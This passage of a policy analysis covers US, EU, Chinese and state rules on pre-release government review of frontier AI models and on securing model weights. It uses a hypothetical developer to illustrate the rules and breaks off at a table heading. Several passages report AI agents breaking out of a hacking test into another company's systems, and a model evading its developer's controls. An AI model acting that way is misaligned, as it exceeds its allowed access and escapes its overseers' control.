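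Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports that the Force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. This is the most important security item the Force has been asked to consider. Such a duty would give officials information that a company might prefer to keep quiet and that neither the Accord nor section 3 guarantees them. The Force can recommend the duty but cannot impose it.

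## Proposals and rules that make government review compulsory

For a year before President Trump returned to office, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 let the US government require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would go further by letting officials delay or stop a release. China already requires an assessment before a public launch, though the assessment covers different dangers.

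### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which made sense because someone who stole the model could remove them.

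Each company had to report on:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The order required companies to describe how they secured their model weights but set no security standard, so a company could comply by reporting that it kept them on a poorly guarded server. Similarly, until the government issued guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report the results of certain tests they had run, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

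Commerce was supposed to decide which models and computers the duty covered. Until it did, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

The order also required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters with fast connections between machines in one data centre and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are well below full speed, and at 40% of the maximum the same work would take 29 days. Officials would therefore have known about almost every place where someone could train a covered model within a month or so.

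### A rule that Commerce never finished

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this power on 26 January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as possible developers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

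The rule would have required quarterly reports covering the previous three months and plans for the next six. A company that stopped meeting the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. The bureau promised to keep the reports confidential.

The bureau had to connect all this to defence supply, so it argued that manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, radar and security software, and that the government therefore needed to know how many companies could provide suitable models and whether those models were safe and hard to sabotage. That is a plausible reading of a broadly worded statute, but a roundabout way to regulate public safety. Congress could have provided a firmer basis by writing the duty into law.

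In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the computing thresholds. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, but covering a harmless model imposes a fairly small burden if the company only has to submit paperwork. The burden would be much greater if the same threshold decided whether the company could release a product.

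Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. The Defense Production Act power did not depend on the order, so a later president could revive the reporting duty without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps that part of the act in force.

Order 14409 now invites developers to share the model itself, from which officials could learn far more than from a report. Under Biden's order, the government sought less but could require developers to provide it, and the order covered training as well as release.

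### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would legally require early access to the model.

Gottheimer presented the bill in September as a check on the most powerful models. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials. The number of developers affected would depend heavily on how the final text and Commerce's regulations define that term.

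The developer of a covered model would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying it after a substantial modification. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Reviews under the voluntary scheme in Order 14409 do not cover help with making such weapons.

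New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access as "full". Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can try to negotiate to keep its model's weights on its own servers. It would lose that option if full access includes a copy of the weights.

The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend that once by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

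Suppose the bill became law as introduced, and Northlake, the imaginary company from the previous section, gave the NSA access to Heron on 30 January 2027. The NSA would have 30 days, until 1 March, to review it, or until 31 March if it extended the review. It might find that Heron helps users attack bank networks and recommend that Northlake block such requests. Northlake would then have to build and test the block before its public launch on 12 April, or postpone the launch. If the NSA had not finished its review by 31 March, Northlake could launch Heron anyway.

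That default protects companies from an agency that stalls, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the NSA is short of staff. The regulations would need to specify when the 30 days begin, because a developer could otherwise submit incomplete documents and let the time run out while officials asked for the rest.

### Bills that would stop a model in other ways

An earlier bill in Congress, from December 2024, would also have made review compulsory. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the bill, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office, required developers to follow testing and cybersecurity standards, and banned the deployment of risky models. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

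The next push came after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability. On 23 July a bipartisan group introduced a House bill that would allow risky models to be shut down or restricted, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

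The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer announced two months after the attack, ties the NSA's review to release. The agents attacked Hugging Face during the developer's own testing, so a review just before launch would have come too late. A shutdown power could apply earlier, but officials would have to learn of the danger in time.

Another proposal would let a judge decide whether to halt a model. Mehr News Agency's *Anthropic's Effort to Intervene in AI Legislation*, a Persian-language report based on Reuters and Politico, describes a bill under which independent evaluators would periodically examine AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours after finishing the evaluation to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to halt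 the model.

Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No agency could suspend a model on its own authority. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflected proposals the company had published.

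A company might well prefer this high bar to an NSA veto, and the court would offer some protection against an administration with a grudge. But the process would be slow. If criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, Commerce would have to assemble evidence and persuade a judge while the attacks continued. An emergency order lasting a few days, with a prompt court hearing, would deal with that better than an unchecked shutdown power or a full court case.

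### What China examines before a public launch

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This includes most general-purpose chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

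Much of the assessment concerns what the model is allowed to say. A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, gives developers numerical tests:

- check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, of which at least 96% must be acceptable;
- check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions by hand, of which at least 90% must be acceptable;
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the ones it should answer.

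The standard lists 31 risks, covering content that violates "core socialist values" (such as calls to overthrow the political system), discrimination, commercial violations (such as leaking trade secrets), harm to people's legal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Cybersecurity is a smaller part of the standard, with measures to protect the service from attackers: separating training computers from those that serve customers, checking open-source components for flaws, guarding against malicious inputs and keeping backups. However, none of the 31 risks specifically concerns a model that helps its users hack, so a model with Mythos's abilities could in principle pass if it gave acceptable answers on everything else.

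The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can keep training during the assessment and serve customers abroad.

| | Order 14110 (revoked) | Order 14409, section 3 | American AI Security Act (proposed) | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Report on training, security and tests | None | Give the NSA access and information | Assess the service and file details |
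| Main dangers considered | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Hacking | Hacking, chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Prohibited or harmful content |
| Power to hold up a release | No | No | Yes, with a time limit | Yes, for public services |

### The case for compulsion and the replies

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, challenged Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a hearing the day after Trump signed Order 14409. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Warner warned that "only a voluntary regime" would put banks and national security at risk. He was talking about the clearinghouse for software flaws, but the argument applies equally to early access, because one company's refusal can expose banks that had no say in the decision.

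Gottheimer makes the same argument about developers. After Mythos, he acknowledged that responsible companies would cooperate with the government, but said "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". In November he added that outside testing organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The strongest reason for a statute is that a voluntary scheme works best with the companies that worry officials least.

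Bessent replied that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". He pointed to his meetings with the AI companies and large banks, and said other industries could learn from the banks' strong security departments. That advice does not address what to do about a developer that refuses to take part.

Warner also called the order a "watered-down" version of an earlier draft. Bessent insisted that the only change was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, from 90 days to 30. His claim is hard to reconcile with the cut in the period of early access to models, which the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, citing The Wall Street Journal, also describes.

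In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which supports regulation, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging start-ups. Large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams that a start-up cannot, but this is mainly a reason to set a high threshold that exempts small companies. It has little bearing on whether the models above the threshold are dangerous.

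On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The company could benefit from such rules, which might replace differing state laws and would also bind its competitors. Its position still makes it harder to claim that the whole industry rejects compulsory rules, but supporting them does not imply accepting an NSA veto over each new model.

### Delay and the cost of repeated reviews

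A review of 30 to 60 days would be much longer than the 12 days that OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The delay might be tolerable for a new flagship model, because the developer could prepare for launch in the meantime. Updates would be a bigger problem. If every substantial modification triggered another month of review, a company that improved its model every few weeks would always have a version waiting.

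A narrow definition of "substantial" would help, such as one covering only changes that noticeably increase a model's dangerous abilities. Developers could run a short agreed test on each update and go back to the NSA only if the score rose past a set level. Security fixes should be exempt, since delaying a repair for a month would defeat the law's purpose.

Clear rules can also save time. In a letter to Bessent about AI agents in finance, Warner argued that "a lack of regulatory clarity stifles innovation". With the bill's deadline, Northlake would at least know the latest date it could expect an answer, which it would not know under Order 14409.

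### Whether the government could do the work

Compulsory review would increase the number of models to test without adding people to test them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that Order 14409 leaves unclear what resources agencies would have for building the test for covered models. The NSA would need a separate budget for compulsory review to meet the bill's deadlines.

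Congress could reduce the NSA's workload by requiring companies to submit reports on all their most powerful models, as Biden's order did, and reserving the full NSA review for models whose reported results looked dangerous. A company might hide or misread a bad result, so the NSA would still have to test some of the other models at random.

### Secrecy under a compulsory scheme

A mandatory review could be just as secret as a voluntary one. Commerce promised confidentiality for reports under Biden's order, and the NSA would have good reason to keep its test questions classified. But the bill would require Commerce to write regulations. Federal agencies normally publish proposed regulations for public comment, though they can sometimes skip this step for national security. Developers and the public would then probably know the deadlines and general criteria, which the administration has kept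 private under Order 14409.

The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Compulsory review would worsen this risk, because a developer that distrusts the government's security can now decline to take part, but under the bill it would have to hand over the information. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the NSA to test models on the developer's computers where possible and to delete information it no longer needs.

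### Competition with China

Opponents of compulsory review worry that it would slow American companies while Chinese rivals catch up. Gottheimer accepts that the race with China matters. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*, he likened it to the Cold War and said the United States had to win "the right way". When he announced his bill in September, he said it was not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation".

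China's rules weaken the argument but don't defeat it. Chinese companies also need official clearance for public services at home, but they can keep training models and selling abroad while they wait. An American company could also keep training during an NSA review, so it would mainly lose sales and publicity rather than two months of research.

The bill could not give American defenders early warning of every dangerous model. If a Chinese developer published a model's weights online, the NSA would get the model no sooner than attackers did. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese models with public weights off federal devices, but a criminal could still use one to attack a hospital.

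### What the November elections changed

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and hold a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

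The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, but unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, probably in a friendlier House. In mid-November Gottheimer listed national security and critical infrastructure among the subjects the new Congress could legislate on.

A Democratic majority will not be enough to pass a bill making government review compulsory. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed. Trump could then veto the bill, and his June order expressly denies any authority for mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

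Among Republicans, Lawler co-sponsored Gottheimer's bill, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write bills and inform Congress's response when AI systems malfunction. Democrats have not agreed on how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

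Democrats also won six more governorships and full control of six more state governments, so states may act before Congress does. A state can require developers to publish test results or report accidents, but it has no agency like the NSA to run a classified review. The new majority may also change the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on developers' duties.

The most immediate change is that, from January, Democratic committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican support. Several have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. A committee could demand the unpublished framework for early access and question the officials who run it. The administration might resist, especially over classified material, but it could not veto a subpoena.

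## Legal duties on developers to secure their models

Reviewing a model before release does little good if someone has already stolen it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that cover more than testing, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules. These laws vary widely in what they require developers to do to secure model weights.

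### Publishing a plan and reaching a standard

A law can require a developer to publish a plan for protecting its weights, or to protect them to a certain standard. Suppose Northlake, the imaginary company from earlier sections, announces that it encrypts its weights and limits access to staff who need it. That could satisfy a duty to publish, even if any competent criminal group could get past those defences. If the law set a standard, a regulator could tell Northlake that its defences were too weak.

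California falls in between because a large developer must also follow the plan it publishes. This makes the plan binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company would break the law if it promised eight layers of protection and built six, but could comply by promising and building only two.

California nearly went further with SB 1047, which would have required developers to have reasonable protections against theft of their models, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. "Reasonable" is vague, but it would have let a court judge whether the protections themselves were adequate.

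### The EU's duty to provide adequate security

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The duty has applied since August 2025, and it covers American companies that offer their models in the EU.

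The article does not define "adequate". An explanatory passage at the start of the act mentions model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, and suggests protecting algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights. The security provisions in the American laws are narrower and concentrate on weights.

Most of the detail is in the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

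Each signatory must set a "security goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The signatory then chooses measures that meet the goal. For unreleased weights, these include:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy;
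- strong encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- access only for the people and programs that need it, with a regular review of who has it;
- limits on how fast data can leave through the software that connects to the model;
- restricted entry to data centres, and background checks on staff with access.

A signatory can use other measures if they achieve the same aims. The code also exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

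The code is weakest on theft by foreign intelligence services. The developer of a model like Mythos could hardly claim that no state would want to steal it, so its security goal should include these services. But the code does not set a level of protection against them. An earlier draft set a minimum of SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but the final version dropped the reference.

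The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

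The Commission sent requests for information in late August, and it can fine a company that gives a false or incomplete answer. Requesting information is the only practical way to start, because the Commission can't judge whether a company's security is adequate without knowing what the company has done.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the company's approach to preventing insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission.

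New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds and also requires developers to publish a framework. They must describe their measures "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe their approach. The difference could matter for the security of model weights, because a company can describe its approach to security without disclosing whether it has isolated the servers that store its best model. The Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

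Neither state requires developers to meet a specific level of security. Developers can also leave sensitive details out of the public versions of their frameworks. They should be able to, since a complete account of their defences would help attackers, but readers have to trust them about the parts left out.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, under SB 315. An auditor can discover, for example, that a company has 40 copies of its weights when its records list four. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan may have to issue a clean report even if the plan is weak.

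### When someone copies the weights

Suppose Northlake launched Heron in Europe and the United States on 12 April 2027. On Monday 3 May its engineers discover that an outsider has copied the weights. Nobody has used the copy to hurt anyone yet. Northlake is large enough for all these laws to apply, and it has signed the EU code.

| Law | Is a report due? | To whom, and by when | Maximum penalty |
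|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, under the code | The EU's AI Office, within 5 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | No | If the theft leads to death or injury: the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | If the theft leads to death or injury: the new state office, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
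| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

In Illinois, whether Northlake must disclose depends on whether SB 315's definition of an incident requires someone to be hurt, as the definitions in California and New York do. If it does, Northlake could lawfully disclose nothing in all three states.

Even in Europe, the clear reporting deadline comes from the voluntary code. The AI Act itself requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that had not signed the code could argue that the theft of a model was not yet a serious incident if no such harm was known.

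The EU and California also penalise different failures. The Commission could fine Northlake for inadequate security even if the company reported the theft within an hour. The maximum fine would be €60 million if Northlake had annual turnover of €2 billion. California could penalise the company only for breaking one of the law's specific duties, such as the duty to follow its own framework. It could not fine Northlake for losing the weights if the company had fully followed a poor framework.

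Under the California and New York laws, the state may not learn that a model has been stolen until someone has been injured or killed. Waiting that long makes little sense, because no one can recall a stolen copy and a report is most useful before the thief has used it. Officials could then warn other developers that the same group might attack them next, or tell hospitals and banks to fix security flaws quickly.

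The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was better on this point because it covered theft of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and removed that category. They also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

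A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares officials many trivial reports. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers any unauthorised access to weights, which read literally could include an engineer opening the wrong folder. Congress could exclude accidental access by employees that the company quickly contains, without making harm a condition for reporting.

Other reporting duties may apply to the same theft. For example, a developer with a defence contract may have to tell the Pentagon, under terms that a later section covers.

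### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and divides the companies above it by size:

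| Group | Size, measured over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

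The bill would require a large developer's framework to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights", which is similar to California's approach. But it would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would have to review them every year. The bill doesn't specify how demanding those requirements should be, so they could make developers meet a security standard rather than just publish a framework, or they could only list the headings each framework must include.

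The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework. The licensed organisations would have a harder job, which is to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. They would report at least every six months and have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. If one decided that a company's protection of its weights was too weak, the process would run as follows:

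1. The organisation sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, with the changes it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the company explains to the organisation what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary its response, including that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

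The bill does not require the company to make the recommended changes, though Commerce's regulations might. The standard for passing is also loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An optimistic company and a cautious assessor could reach opposite conclusions about the same security arrangements, because no one knows how to quantify a new model's benefits or the chance that a thief would misuse it.

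After the theft of Heron, the Under Secretary could immediately order an extra assessment if Northlake were in the largest group. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The bill lets the Secretary tie such an order to "specified safeguards or security measures".

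The government could use that power to stop Northlake from selling Heron, but not to stop the thief from using the stolen copy, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might otherwise turn to export controls, which they used against Anthropic in June, but the bill would rule those out for this purpose. A company would at least know which procedure applied and where it could challenge the decision.

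The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding the act's coverage. But if better methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, only Congress could bring that model under the act.

The bill creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report an incident, but as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, it does not protect employees who use the channel from losing their jobs. ARI, an advocacy group, overstates this gap when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. The lack of protection matters particularly when weights are stolen, because the company may be the only one that knows about the theft and has strong commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

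### Keeping a model inside its test

The FRONTIER Act's provision on weights deals with people who break in to steal a model. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for new language on containment and for a committee vote in September.

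As introduced, the bill would probably have required a report on the attack, because it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident even if no one is hurt and even if the company has not released the model. It would not have required OpenAI to isolate the test properly. A containment rule could do that, for instance by requiring the network limits that the NSA and CISA recommended for AI agents in October. Those limits would also help against theft by making it harder to send weights out.

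### Whether federal law should replace state law

Section 9 is the most disputed part of the bill. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports, including reports of stolen weights. States could still apply general laws, regulate the people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

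For a theft like Northlake's, the trade would be good for the public, because it would replace two state duties that don't apply until someone is hurt with a federal duty to report within 72 hours. State attorneys general could request copies of the reports and sue to enforce the duty. But if Commerce wrote weak rules, California could no longer make up for them with stricter ones.

Section 9 has a gap, perhaps an accidental one, because none of its three areas is the security of the weights themselves. On a literal reading, a state could still require developers to protect their weights against criminal groups, as long as it didn't also require them to publish plans, hire auditors or report incidents. A court might see such a law as a way around the act, and the state would find it hard to enforce without any of those requirements.

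The bill grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June and later split into 11 bills. The draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws on how companies build models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, who objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies with more force to section 9 of the bill as introduced, which has no end date.

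On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one standard across all 50 states and warned that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. His warning is fair for AI law in general, where a start-up may face several definitions of an AI product, but much weaker for the state duties on model weights. Those duties fall mainly on companies with revenue above $500 million, and California and New York copied most of their definitions from each other.

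The association also estimates that displacing state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects, on its own assumptions, from faster use of AI. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so Congress cannot use it to tell what the rules on frontier models cost.

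Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Trahan has moved in the same direction. On 19 November she published an outline that would make section 9 a floor, overriding weaker state laws but preserving more protective ones. It would presumably override California's 15-day deadline for reports. Other state laws would be harder to classify. One that required reports within 24 hours, but only after an injury, would be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.

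Attempts to override state AI laws without a federal statute have not settled whether those laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Trump's December 2025 order, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. An order can pressure a state into changing its law, but only Congress can clearly displace one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

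### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. Subramanyam did not get the September vote he wanted. By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI package on the House floor in December.

After the elections, the sponsors seemed less likely to keep working together. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor for state laws, she wants to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. By the end of November, she had released an outline of a new bill but not its text.

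She also has competition from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January and is writing his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he would reject federal rules that stop states from going further. The current bill will expire in January. Its most likely replacement would be tougher on developers and have fewer Republican sponsors, which would help it in the House but not in the Senate.

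### How firm developers' own promises are

The American laws rely on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves, so the quality of those frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

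Companies scored only slightly better on the part of the assessment that includes protection against model theft, with a median of 21%. That part also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so the score does not measure the security of weights alone. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion in that part would have scored 54%, so companies could improve considerably without developing new practices.

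The scores are harsh by design, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do in practice. The scores involve judgement and date from 2025, before any of the state laws took effect.

For lawmakers, the more useful finding is that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some measure risk against what competitors are doing, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of a company's framework under California's law. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that Northlake had broken a promise to secure its weights "as appropriate",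 so a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to keep such phrases.

### Whether the law should name a level

None of these laws specifies a level of protection that an outsider could test. The AI Act's requirement of "adequate" protection comes closest, but a company and the Commission could argue for years about whether a particular defence met it. A law could require the developer of a highly capable model to withstand a specified type of attacker, such as a well-funded criminal group, and to prove it by letting independent specialists try to steal the weights. Legislators could take the wording from RAND's security levels, which Google DeepMind has already used in its safety framework to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

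The usual objection to fixed standards, that they become outdated quickly, is a strong one. A list of defences written in 2024 would not have accounted for agents that can search a company's network for flaws continuously, and a developer that met every item might overestimate its security. Companies might also spend money on compliance rather than on the weakness that most worries their own security staff.

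The objection that security rules go out of date applies more to rules that list specific tools than to rules that name the attackers a developer must keep out. A required type of encryption may become obsolete, but a duty to keep out criminal syndicates stays current because developers must improve their defences as the criminals improve. Governments can also update technical rules without passing a new law. This June, CISA replaced its 2021 deadlines for repairing software, and the FRONTIER Act would require the Department of Commerce to review its requirements every year.

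Testing is a more serious problem. A hired team can show that the defences are inadequate by stealing the model's weights, but if it gives up after a month, a more skilled team or one with more time might still succeed. Since even experts disagree about RAND's upper security levels, no one could substantiate a certificate that a model is secure against foreign intelligence services.

Lawmakers could still start with protection against criminals and insiders, where experts agree more. They could require it for any model above a certain level of capability, have it tested every year, and leave the choice of tools to the regulator. Companies will need help from governments, as well as rules, to defend against the strongest states.

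## Protecting models and trade secrets from foreign theft

Developers depend on governments to identify the foreign groups trying to break in and to punish them, because laws that require developers to guard their models do neither. How much a government can do depends on how the developer loses its technology.

Northlake, the imaginary company that built Heron, faces several threats. An intruder could copy Heron's weights. An engineer could take the company's training methods to a competitor. A competitor could pose as thousands of ordinary customers and train its own model on Heron's answers, a practice called distillation. Someone could also tamper with Heron so that it works against its users.

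| Route | What the attacker gains | Public evidence | Main legal tools in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
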